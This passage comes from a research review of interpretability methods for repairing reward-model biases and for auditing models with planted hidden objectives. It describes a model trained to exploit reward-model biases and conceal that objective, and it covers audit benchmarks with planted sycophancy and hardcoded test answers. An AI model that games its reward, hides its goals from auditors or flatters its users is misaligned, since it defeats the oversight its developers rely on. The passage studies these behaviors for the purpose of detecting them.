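HARVE applies a fixed set of edits, but a bias that matters in one dataset may be harmless in another. Liu and colleagues' BiasReducer prepares a separate edit for each attribute that its SAE-like network tracks. Each edit follows the covariance Cₐ = Cov(h, zₐ) between the hidden state h and the network's activation zₐ for attribute a.

For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes once by how closely the reward varies with each one and again by how much each edit would change the scores. It then adds the two ranks and applies the edits for the attributes with the best combined ranks. This requires no labels showing which answers are better. With only 100 unlabeled examples, the selection matched the full-dataset selection 89% of the time.

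The version that combines several edits raised average accuracy by 8.3 points on RM-Bench's Hard split, 18.0 points on a test built from human votes that conflict with common style preferences, and 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench. The better of two retraining methods gained 4.2, 4.8 and 4.6 points on the same tests, respectively. Retraining still did better on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five reward models, and the 18.0-point gain raised average accuracy from only 33% to 51%.

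Liu and colleagues then trained two small policies with the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral. The average answer from Qwen3 4B grew from 274 words to 331 with the original scores and to 285 with the edited ones. The edit also reduced sycophancy, as rated by Claude Sonnet 5, and the rated quality of the answers was about the same or better. This is more encouraging than Fein and colleagues' result for sycophancy, but the test didn't separately measure helpful agreement, which projection had destroyed. It also used only one edited reward model, and removing a list of biases can push a policy towards others that aren't on the list.

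### CIRM: holding individual neurons constant

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edited individual neurons. Their method, CIRM, targets five cues: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and words copied from the prompt. Using 500 examples from RewardBench, they found the neurons whose activations at the last token correlated most strongly with each cue, positively or negatively. When the reward model scores an answer, CIRM sets these neurons to their median values.

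The idea is to compare two answers as if they had the same amount of each cue:

r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two answers, each paired with the prompt, and m* is the set of median activations. This works only if the selected neurons encode the cue and little else, which correlation alone can't establish. Holding the same number of randomly chosen neurons constant would have helped test this, but the comparison methods did not include it.

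A search over the number of neurons for each cue selected 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, and 0.085% in the larger FsfairX. The table compares CIRM's results on RM-Bench with those of a penalty of 0.001 points per character and of Huang and colleagues' length correction.

| Repair | GRM: Easy | GRM: Hard | GRM: overall | FsfairX: Easy | FsfairX: Hard | FsfairX: overall |
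|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 45.7 | 68.0 | 88.4 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Length penalty | 84.0 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 82.4 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Length correction | 69.5 | 67.0 | 68.9 | 59.6 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| CIRM | 86.2 | 47.6 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

A successfully repaired reward model should lose some accuracy on Easy. Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that CIRM avoids the large losses there that the other methods cause, but its effect is small mostly because it changed so little. The length penalty had the highest overall accuracy for FsfairX and tied for the highest for GRM.

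They also used the repaired reward models to label preference data for training two chat models. Most win rates on AlpacaEval rose, including those of the chat models trained on FsfairX's labels. But CIRM had not reduced FsfairX's tendency to pick longer answers, which it did 63.2% of the time before the repair and 63.4% after. The gains with FsfairX must therefore have a cause other than reduced length bias, possibly chance variation between training runs.

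### Does a repair need a sparse autoencoder?

Sun and colleagues said effective debiasing requires sparse decomposition, because subtracting the average Markdown difference without an SAE cut average accuracy on RM-Bench to between 48% and 60%, close to guessing. Fein and colleagues also used an average difference, but in a very different way, and their reward models kept nearly all of their accuracy.

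| | Sun and colleagues' comparison | Fein and colleagues' repair |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the network | Each of several target layers | Final hidden state only |
| Tokens | The sequence of hidden states | Last token |
| Operation | h − d | h − (h · p)p |
| Amount removed | The same for every text | Depends on the text |
| Biases | Markdown | Length, hedging, position |

The most important difference may be whether the method subtracts the bias direction or projects it out. Subtracting a fixed vector just before a linear reward head shifts every score by the same amount, so it can't change a ranking. In the toy model, the average difference d between answers with five bullets and plain ones is 5 in the bullet coordinate. Subtracting d from every final hidden state lowers every score by 2.5 points, so the wrong answer with bullets still beats the correct plain one. Projection lowers the score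 of the answer with five bullets by 2.5 points and leaves the plain answer's score unchanged.

Subtracting d at an earlier layer can change rankings because the later layers respond nonlinearly. But a plain answer has no Markdown to remove, so the subtraction can push its activations outside the range that later layers normally receive. Subtracting at several layers could make this worse, since the difference measured at one layer already includes effects from the layers before it.

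Subtraction failed in more than one way. It reversed the formatting preference of Sun and colleagues' Skywork model, whose accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on Easy and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on Hard. Another model, QRM, scored between 46% and 50% on all three splits, so it had lost most of its ability to judge answers.

This comparison shows that one crude edit fails, but not that a repair needs an SAE. HARVE, which doesn't use an SAE, raised accuracy on the Hard split for seven of its eight reward models, though it didn't report results for Easy or Normal. BiasReducer uses an SAE-like network, but its gains came from the covariance directions, not the network's own dictionary directions.

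An SAE could still work better in the early layers, where Sun and colleagues found most of the Markdown features and Shinoda and colleagues found most of the neurons that track style. Fein and colleagues did not test Markdown, early layers or SAE ablation, and Sun and colleagues did not test projection. A direct comparison would test both methods on the same Markdown pairs and reward model, at the same layer and at the final hidden state, and report all three RM-Bench splits.

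## A blind audit of a model trained to exploit reward-model biases

An auditor who finds ten biases in a reward model usually can't tell whether the model had ten or fifty. To measure what an audit misses, researchers need a model with planted faults. The SHIFT experiment had a planted gender confound, and Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy injected biases into reward scores, but in both cases the people running the test knew what had been planted. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a chat model to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

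The teams audited a policy model, so they were looking for a harm that biased reward models might cause. No team searched a reward model for proxy features.

### How the researchers planted the objective

The researchers started with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained it further in three stages.

1. **Documents.** The model trained on 522,670 synthetic documents, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs. They described a fictional Oxford study that had found 52 biases in reward models. According to the documents, reward models favor recipes with chocolate and Python code with camelCase names, which break the language's usual style, and they penalize advice to see a doctor.
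2. **Demonstrations.** The researchers told the model to maximize its reward-model score and had it plan each answer in a hidden scratchpad. They then removed the instructions and the planning, and trained the model on about 74,000 of the remaining question-and-answer pairs.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model earned a reward for exploiting the biases and a large penalty for mentioning them. A quarter of the prompts were attempts to make it reveal its objective.

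No actual reward model took part. Claude 3.6 Sonnet checked which biases each answer exploited, because real reward models penalize such answers.

The second and third stages covered only 47 of the 52 biases. The researchers removed demonstrations where any of the other five could have applied. The table shows how often the model exploited a bias when it had the opportunity.

| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
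|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After the demonstrations | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original rates aren't zero because some of these features occur anyway, such as chocolate in recipes. The increase in the last column is the important result. One held-out bias favored poems followed by extra rhyming lines about the task. The trained model wrote such lines although no demonstration had contained them. When the researchers skipped the documents, the model exploited biases much less, so the fully trained model was apparently applying what it had learned from the documents.

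In a second test, the researchers gave the model several unrelated news articles, one of which described a newly discovered bias, such as a preference for code blocks. They then asked the model about a different article. After the full training, the model was more likely to follow the new bias if the article attributed it to reward models than if the article attributed a bias to others, such as mathematicians. This is further evidence that the model had learned a general tendency to do what reward models supposedly favor, not just a list of habits.

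### How the four teams fared

The teams had one day for an open-ended investigation, then up to two more days (one for Team 4) to explain why the model added extra lines after poems. To win, a team had to attribute this behavior to the model's knowledge of reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of the biases.

Teams 1, 2 and 3 received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The largest sample contained 4.5 million text sequences, of which about 450 came from the synthetic documents. Team 4 could only send the model prompts and read its answers. The times below run until a team discovered that the model had learned about the biases. Elapsed hours include only time when at least one member was working.

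| Team | Access | What led to the discovery | Elapsed hours | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | SAE features and prefilled answers | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Prefilled answers and keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and answers only | Not found | 14+ | 70+ |

One researcher on Team 1 gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the SAE features most active at the final period. After going through almost 200 features, the researcher found one related to reward-model biases. The training texts that activated it most strongly included some of the synthetic documents.

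Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its odd habits. The team then found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed direction, for example to recommend a movie at the end of an unrelated answer. Similar features led the team to a few training examples where the researchers had failed to remove the scratchpad. Finally, the team gave the model a list of the odd behaviors, and the eighth most active feature was about reward-model biases.

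Team 3 used prefilling, writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. One opening was a fake planning note that ended "I should remember not to mention." Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for these terms when it found a synthetic document by accident, after searching for a fictional person's name from another training example.

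Team 4 never found the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviors. Without the training data, they couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that someone had trained the model on each odd behavior directly. Team 3 had the weights but only sampled answers from the model, so the main difference between the two teams was access to the training data. Team 4's members also came from outside Anthropic, which may have mattered.

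The times are a poor basis for comparing methods. Teams 1 and 2 were originally one team, and the organizers split it after one member solved the game before most of the others had woken up. Team 1's time is therefore the best result from a larger group. Before the game, another researcher tested a prototype with the same access as Teams 1 and 2 and failed to find the objective in nine hours.

### Did the SAEs reveal hidden knowledge?

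Marks and colleagues first thought the SAE had uncovered information in the model that its responses didn't reveal. They then used Team 1's sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning. A synthetic document came up 20th. The search used a small outside model and no information from the audited one, so the SAE could also have been matching text about AI behavior. The researchers already knew what they were looking for, but the search would have required reading far fewer items than Team 1 read.

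SAEs did better than semantic search when the starting point was an example of the behavior. A recipe with inappropriate chocolate has little in common with a document about reward models, and semantic search usually failed to connect the two, while SAE features often succeeded. Two features about reward-model biases were also active on more than 90% of generic chats, at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which suggests that they tracked more than the topic of the text.

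There is less evidence about how the features affect the output. Changing their activations affected how likely the model was to write biased text, but for some biases the effect went in the wrong direction. The researchers could identify the relevant features reliably only by using large changes and ignoring the direction of the effect.

Questioning also worked fairly well. With Team 3's prefilled opening, 11% of answers mentioned reward models or RLHF. When the researchers had the model continue ordinary text about "the assistant" instead of a chat, 11.4% of the continuations contained crucial information about the biases. An auditor can't question a reward model this way, because it returns only a score, but could still use data search and SAEs.

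### Repeating the audit with less help from the data

All three successful teams relied on documents that stated the secret explicitly. A real model might learn to exploit a reward model without such documents, and later experiments tested how well auditors do with less help from the documents.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Their model also exploited held-out biases, and it was harder to question than the original. After they trained it to conceal its objective, having it continue ordinary text about the assistant almost never revealed that objective.

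Sheshadri and colleagues also examined the model with a public SAE that had not been trained on the documents. One of the SAE's 20 most active features at the start of the assistant's turn was also active where the model exploited several different biases. But in the original Llama model, that feature is mainly active on scientific and technical text, including chemistry. They did not run an auditing game, so they don't know whether an auditor would have recognized the feature's significance.

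Anthropic has also had AI agents repeat the original audit. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), a single agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools won the auditing game 13% of the time. Agents tended to get stuck on early hypotheses, and combining many agents' findings raised the rate to 42%. The developers had used the same game to improve the agents, so these rates may not carry over to other models.

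Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that these agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the documents but failed with one trained without them. The paper introduced a tool made of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

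The researchers trained this tool and a new SAE on generic text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the audited model's training data, agents with the tool found the objective 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without the tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for reward-model bias in general.

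The new tool may have had an advantage over the SAE because its describing model started as a copy of the audited model, which had already been trained on the documents. When a description names the Oxford study, some of that information may come from the copy's training rather than from the activation. The description would still help an auditor find the objective, but it would be less reliable evidence of what the activation contains.

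Data search remained a strong method. Agents that could search only the collection containing the synthetic documents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The new tool gave these agents no further benefit. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, because they expected the fault to come from that data and mostly searched there instead.

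### Comparing tools on many planted behaviors

Auditing a single model can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) introduces 56 chat models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, including flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, and hardcoding the answers to software tests. An investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model and submitted ten guesses about the planted behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right.

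With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were still forms of questioning. In each, a second language model wrote many varied prompts and collected the answers:

- **Text completion**, in which the audited model continues text outside a chat, reached 58.0%.
- **Simulated users**, in which it writes the user's next message, reached 53.2%.
- **Prefilled answers** reached 51.6%.

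When the agent had to write the prompts for these methods itself, it did no better than with ordinary chat.

SAEs gave little benefit with any type of model. The effect of interpretability tools as a group depended on how the researchers had trained the models. The models had learned their behavior from either documents or example conversations, and the researchers had also used one of two methods to train them not to admit it. For models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, the five tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points. Agents sometimes wasted time on false leads from the tools.

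SAEs did help in some cases. For one set of models that were skeptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE, and 15 with prefilled answers and varied prompts. In models that hardcoded test answers, the SAE showed features for the format of programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about coding and missed the behavior. An agent stronger than Haiku 4.5 might have made better use of the same features.

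Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of training more closely in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven methods to train three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, into small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but the success of interpretability tools still varied a lot between training methods. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers built them into the model's original preference training instead of adding them afterwards. The researchers left SAEs out of their main comparison because SAEs gave little valid signal.

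This matters for the original game because Anthropic's researchers added the documents after Claude 3.5 Haiku's normal training, so the objective may have been easier to find than one that emerged during that training. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied models with planted demographic biases in clinical reasoning and also found that the training method affects audit results.

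### Behaviors that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the tools on behaviors that had arisen naturally. An agent looked for unexpected behavior in a model's answers, edited the prompts and measured what changed. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b," the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the model had relied on the names.

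The researchers then gave another agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behavior. SAEs, natural language autoencoders and a third tool that answers questions about activations did not improve its predictions. The tools' outputs usually included both the edited feature and the behavior, but rarely indicated whether one caused the other. For edits that did change the behavior, the natural language autoencoder's output included the causal link only 0.6% of the time.

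Karvonen and colleagues point out that an auditor with access to the model can run the edit instead of predicting its effect. Their test also provides the hypothesis, whereas the hardest part of the hidden-objective game was thinking of reward-model biases at all. A tool that fails this test could still help an auditor choose which edits to try.

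## What happens when outputs are optimized against a repaired reward model

Developers repair a reward model to get better answers from a policy, but researchers have mostly tested repairs on fixed pairs of answers. If the repaired model still overrates another trait, training can increase that trait in the policy's new answers, even if the fixed pairs contained too little of it for anyone to notice the overrating.

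A repair can also change traits that it doesn't target. For example, if long answers contain more hedging, a reward model that favors length indirectly encourages hedging, and removing the preference for length can make the policy sound more certain.

### How one bias can replace another

*Reward Bias Substitution* names and formally defines this problem by comparing a policy trained on the original scores with one trained on the repaired scores. A repair causes bias substitution if average answer quality falls or stays the same while another spurious feature changes. A feature is spurious here if it carries no information about quality once the other features are known. If quality falls and no other spurious feature changes, the repair is an overcorrection.

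A simple case, adapted from the paper's proof, shows why fixed pairs can't distinguish these outcomes. Suppose a reward model adds up an answer's length, confidence and quality, and the repair removes length from the sum. On test answers where the three are unrelated, the repair looks perfect, because the score no longer depends on length and depends on the other two as before.

Training starts from a policy whose answers may combine these features differently. If the features are normally distributed, the average of feature j after training is

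(1/β) Σₖ wₖ ρⱼₖ

standard deviations above where it started. Here wₖ is the weight of feature k in the score, ρⱼₖ is the correlation between features j and k in the starting policy's answers, and β sets how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. The table uses β = 1 and assumes that confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Confidence, original → repaired scores | Quality, original → repaired scores | Outcome |
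|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Successful repair |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.5 → 1.0 | Better answers, but more confident ones |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.5 → 1.0 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the repair and the test answers are the same in every row. Only the starting policy differs, so no statistic calculated from the test answers can predict the outcome, even if the auditor knows the true quality of each answer. The proof requires that the test answers come from a source other than the policy. If they came from the policy, an auditor could estimate the effect of training by giving high-scoring answers more weight.

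The formula implies that removing length from the score leaves confidence unchanged if the two are uncorrelated, so a repair doesn't automatically push a policy towards another bias. The paper's definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests, because it includes any change in another spurious feature. In the paper's example, length and confidence rise together, so the repair lowers both, and this still counts as substitution.

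### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

To look for substitution in practice, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward model was Skywork-V2-8B, the one that often favors triple spaces. They subtracted a penalty for length:

score = reward − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

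They trained four policies at each of three penalty strengths.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (written answers) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers abandoned after the user objected | 58% | 65% | 60% |

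With λ = 8, shortening an answer from 204 to 170 tokens reduces the length penalty by 2.72 points, so the shorter answer gets a higher total reward unless the reward model scores the longer one at least 2.72 points higher before the penalty. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that margin corresponds to a 94% predicted chance that a person would prefer the longer answer. A penalty this large can reward a policy for leaving out useful content.

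The gap between stated confidence and accuracy on TriviaQA grew from 24 points to 43. Lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 extra points, and higher confidence for the other 4. Stated confidence also became a worse predictor of which answers were right, with its AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to their values before training, so the penalty caused the damage, which a developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have missed.

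It's less clear that confidence replaced length. The researchers suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which reward models tend to give low scores. But they did not test whether the reward model's preference for confidence caused the change, or whether the policy refused more questions. Accuracy varied widely between training runs, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% at the strongest penalty.

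The reward model may have had little length bias to repair. Training without a penalty lengthened the average answer only from 192 to 204 tokens, and Fein and colleagues had found that the same reward model often ranked long correct solutions too low. The researchers chose the penalty's strength without estimating how much the reward model favored length, so the experiment shows the danger of overcorrecting at least as clearly as it shows substitution.

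Sycophancy was another plausible substitute. Eight chat models gave 14,375 answers to users describing personal conflicts. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, answers that endorsed the user's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might favor endorsement. In the GRPO experiment, however, the share of correct answers that the policy abandoned under pressure showed no clear trend.

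Shinoda and colleagues reported a small change that looks more like substitution. After training on labels from the reward model GRM, Gemma 2 used an average of 0.50 exclamation marks per answer. The average was 0.66 when the labels were adjusted with a length penalty and 0.62 with Huang and colleagues' length correction. With CIRM, which also targets exclamation marks, it was 0.49. Neither length repair increased the average when the labels came from the reward model FsfairX.

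### A correction that failed under selection

A repair can also fail in best-of-N selection. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares three authors with Fein and colleagues' study, examines Huang and colleagues' correction on the same five reward models. That correction had looked successful across the whole pool of answers.

Among answers to the same prompt, the correction created new length preferences whose direction depended on the task. For Skywork's Qwen3 8B model, the correlation between length and reward went from 0.07 to −0.14 on AlpacaEval's general instructions, and from about zero to 0.13 on math problems. When AllenAI's model picked the best of 64 math solutions, the correction lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. Accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points for the other four models. The researchers did not measure other biases in the selected answers, so these results don't show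 whether another bias replaced the length bias or the correction went too far.

### Testing a repair on optimized answers

The paper proposes a better way to test repairs. A developer would run best-of-N or a short round of reinforcement learning with both the original and the repaired reward model, then compare the quality, length, confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. The paper recommends using at least two starting policies from different model families, because the same repair can help one policy and harm another.

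If quality falls, the developer should try the repair at partial strength. An improvement at half strength would mean the full repair went too far. If no strength helps, the repair has probably removed something the reward model needed.

The developer should also report the spread of scores before and after the repair. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β, so the policy moves less from its starting point. A repair that passes all these tests could still have increased a bias that nobody measured.

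None of the 30 published repairs in the paper's survey came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. Five lowered the quality of the policy's answers in at least one setting. Twelve improved it, but their developers did not track enough other biases. For the remaining thirteen, the developers either did not measure the effect on quality or did not separate it from the effects of other changes.

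A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs still partly predicts how well a policy optimized against it will perform. In an experiment described in the survey, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and optimized a policy against each. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and policy performance, as scored by the other reward models, was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

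### When better answers carry the bias

Optimization can even spread a trait that the reward model penalizes. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a policy to give both helpful answers that repeatedly mentioned "AI" and poor or harmful answers that didn't. They mostly limited this behavior to prompts containing "can you" to make it harder to notice.

They then used four outside reward models to select the best of up to 16 answers. One of these was SARM, the reward model built from SAE features. They also scored 1,000 matched pairs, which GPT-4.1 mini wrote to have similar content, one with the keyword and one without.

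| Reward model | Matched pairs where the "AI" version won | Policy's answers with "AI", average score | Policy's answers without "AI", average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 24% | −6.3 | −37.4 |
| SARM | 14% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 13% | 6.4 | −0.1 |
| QRM | 30% | 2.4 | 1.4 |

All four models usually gave the version without the keyword "AI" a higher score. But among the policy's own answers, those with the keyword scored higher on average because they were better. As the number of candidates grew, the selected answers mentioned "AI" more often.

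In the matched pairs, adding the keyword lowered Skywork's scores by 4.5 points on average. Among the policy's answers, those with the keyword scored 31 points higher than those without it. If the keyword lowered those scores by the same 4.5 points, the difference in quality raised them by about 36 points. A repair that stopped the keyword from affecting the score would remove this small penalty, so selection would favor answers with the keyword slightly more.

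An audit that tests only the keyword would correctly show that these reward models don't favor it, but would wrongly suggest that optimization won't spread it. To predict whether the keyword will spread, an auditor also has to know how it relates to quality in a particular policy's answers. The auditor could sample answers from the policy and compare how often the keyword appears before and after selection.

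Hahm and colleagues confirmed that the link between the keyword "AI" and answer quality matters by weakening it, this time using reward models trained on each policy's answers. When answers with "AI" were only slightly better than answers without it, selecting the best of 16 answers instead of taking a single one raised the keyword's frequency from 11% to 33%. When both kinds of answers were about equally good, the frequency didn't rise.

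The problem can get worse when developers collect new preference data from such a policy, because a label records which answer is better but not why. In a survey covering 993 prompts, the answer people chose as best had the keyword and the one they chose as worst lacked it 36% of the time, while the reverse happened 1.3% of the time. A reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings of similar answers preferred the answer with the keyword in 77% of matched pairs.

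Reinforcement learning against reward models trained on this data also raised the keyword's frequency in policies that had never learned to link it with quality, from 10% to 21% in a Qwen3 model and from 11% to 15% in a Llama model.

Three existing methods for making reward models more robust didn't solve the problem. With InfoRM, which uses an information bottleneck, the keyword appeared in at most 59% of the trained policy's answers, and with RRM, which uses data augmentation, in at most 67%. But these policies beat the starting policy only 64% and 70% of the time, respectively. WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, produced a policy that beat the starting policy more than 90% of the time but used the keyword in nearly every answer.

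The experiment made the link between the keyword and quality unusually strong. The instructions for writing the poor answers asked for harmful advice, so a good reward model should give those answers low scores. Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same problem arises in ordinary training.

### Policies trained on repaired reward models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repaired a reward model after an interpretability audit, used it to train a policy with reinforcement learning, and had people judge the results. Several did some of these steps. In an earlier attempt, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) used a probe to measure sycophancy inside a reward model and subtracted the result from the model's score.

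| Repair | How the answers were optimized | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues' projection | Best of 64 | Math accuracy, win rates from a language model |
| Papadatos and Freedman's probe penalty | Best of up to 32 | Sycophancy rated by GPT-4, but not quality |
| BiasReducer | Training two small policies | Length, sycophancy and quality rated by a language model |
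| CIRM (Shinoda and colleagues) | Training on pairs labeled by the reward model | Ratings from GPT-4 models, accuracy on TruthfulQA |
| SteerRM (Sun and colleagues) | None reported | Accuracy on fixed pairs |
| *RewardExplainer* | None reported | Accuracy on fixed pairs |

Papadatos and Freedman's penalty reduced sycophancy in the selected answers, but without a measure of quality, its effect on how good those answers were is unknown. Song and colleagues (2026) adjusted rewards using SAE features. According to the survey in *Reward Bias Substitution*, their method improved results for every combination of policy, dataset and reward model tested, but the team did not track other biases.

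Shinoda and colleagues trained their chat models with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The reward model only picked the best and worst of five existing answers to each prompt. This is a weaker test than reinforcement learning, because the chat model can't keep generating new answers and learning from their scores.

With labels from the repaired GRM, Llama 3 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 37.5% to 41.9%. A simple length penalty raised it to 44.5% but lowered the unadjusted win rate. TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common misconceptions, doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. Across the four combinations of chat model and reward model, CIRM changed the TruthfulQA score by between −0.3 and +1.0 points.

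The same experiments also show that a reward model's benchmark scores can be a poor guide to the quality of the resulting policy. A 70-billion-parameter reward model had the highest overall accuracy on both benchmarks, but the chat models trained on its labels did only about as well as those trained with the much smaller repaired models.

Two related studies trained policies but did not test this kind of repair. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates out spurious information during reward-model training and reports that this produces better policies. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses interpretability to supply the reward itself. A language model rated the trained policy's answers better 50.9% of the time, so their overall quality was about the same as before training.

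People have judged the results of at least one repair that didn't come from an interpretability audit. In 2023 Shen and colleagues trained a small extra model to absorb the length bias, then discarded that model before reinforcement learning. People preferred the resulting policy to one trained with an ordinary reward model 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half, and its answers were shorter. The researchers did not measure whether other biases had increased.
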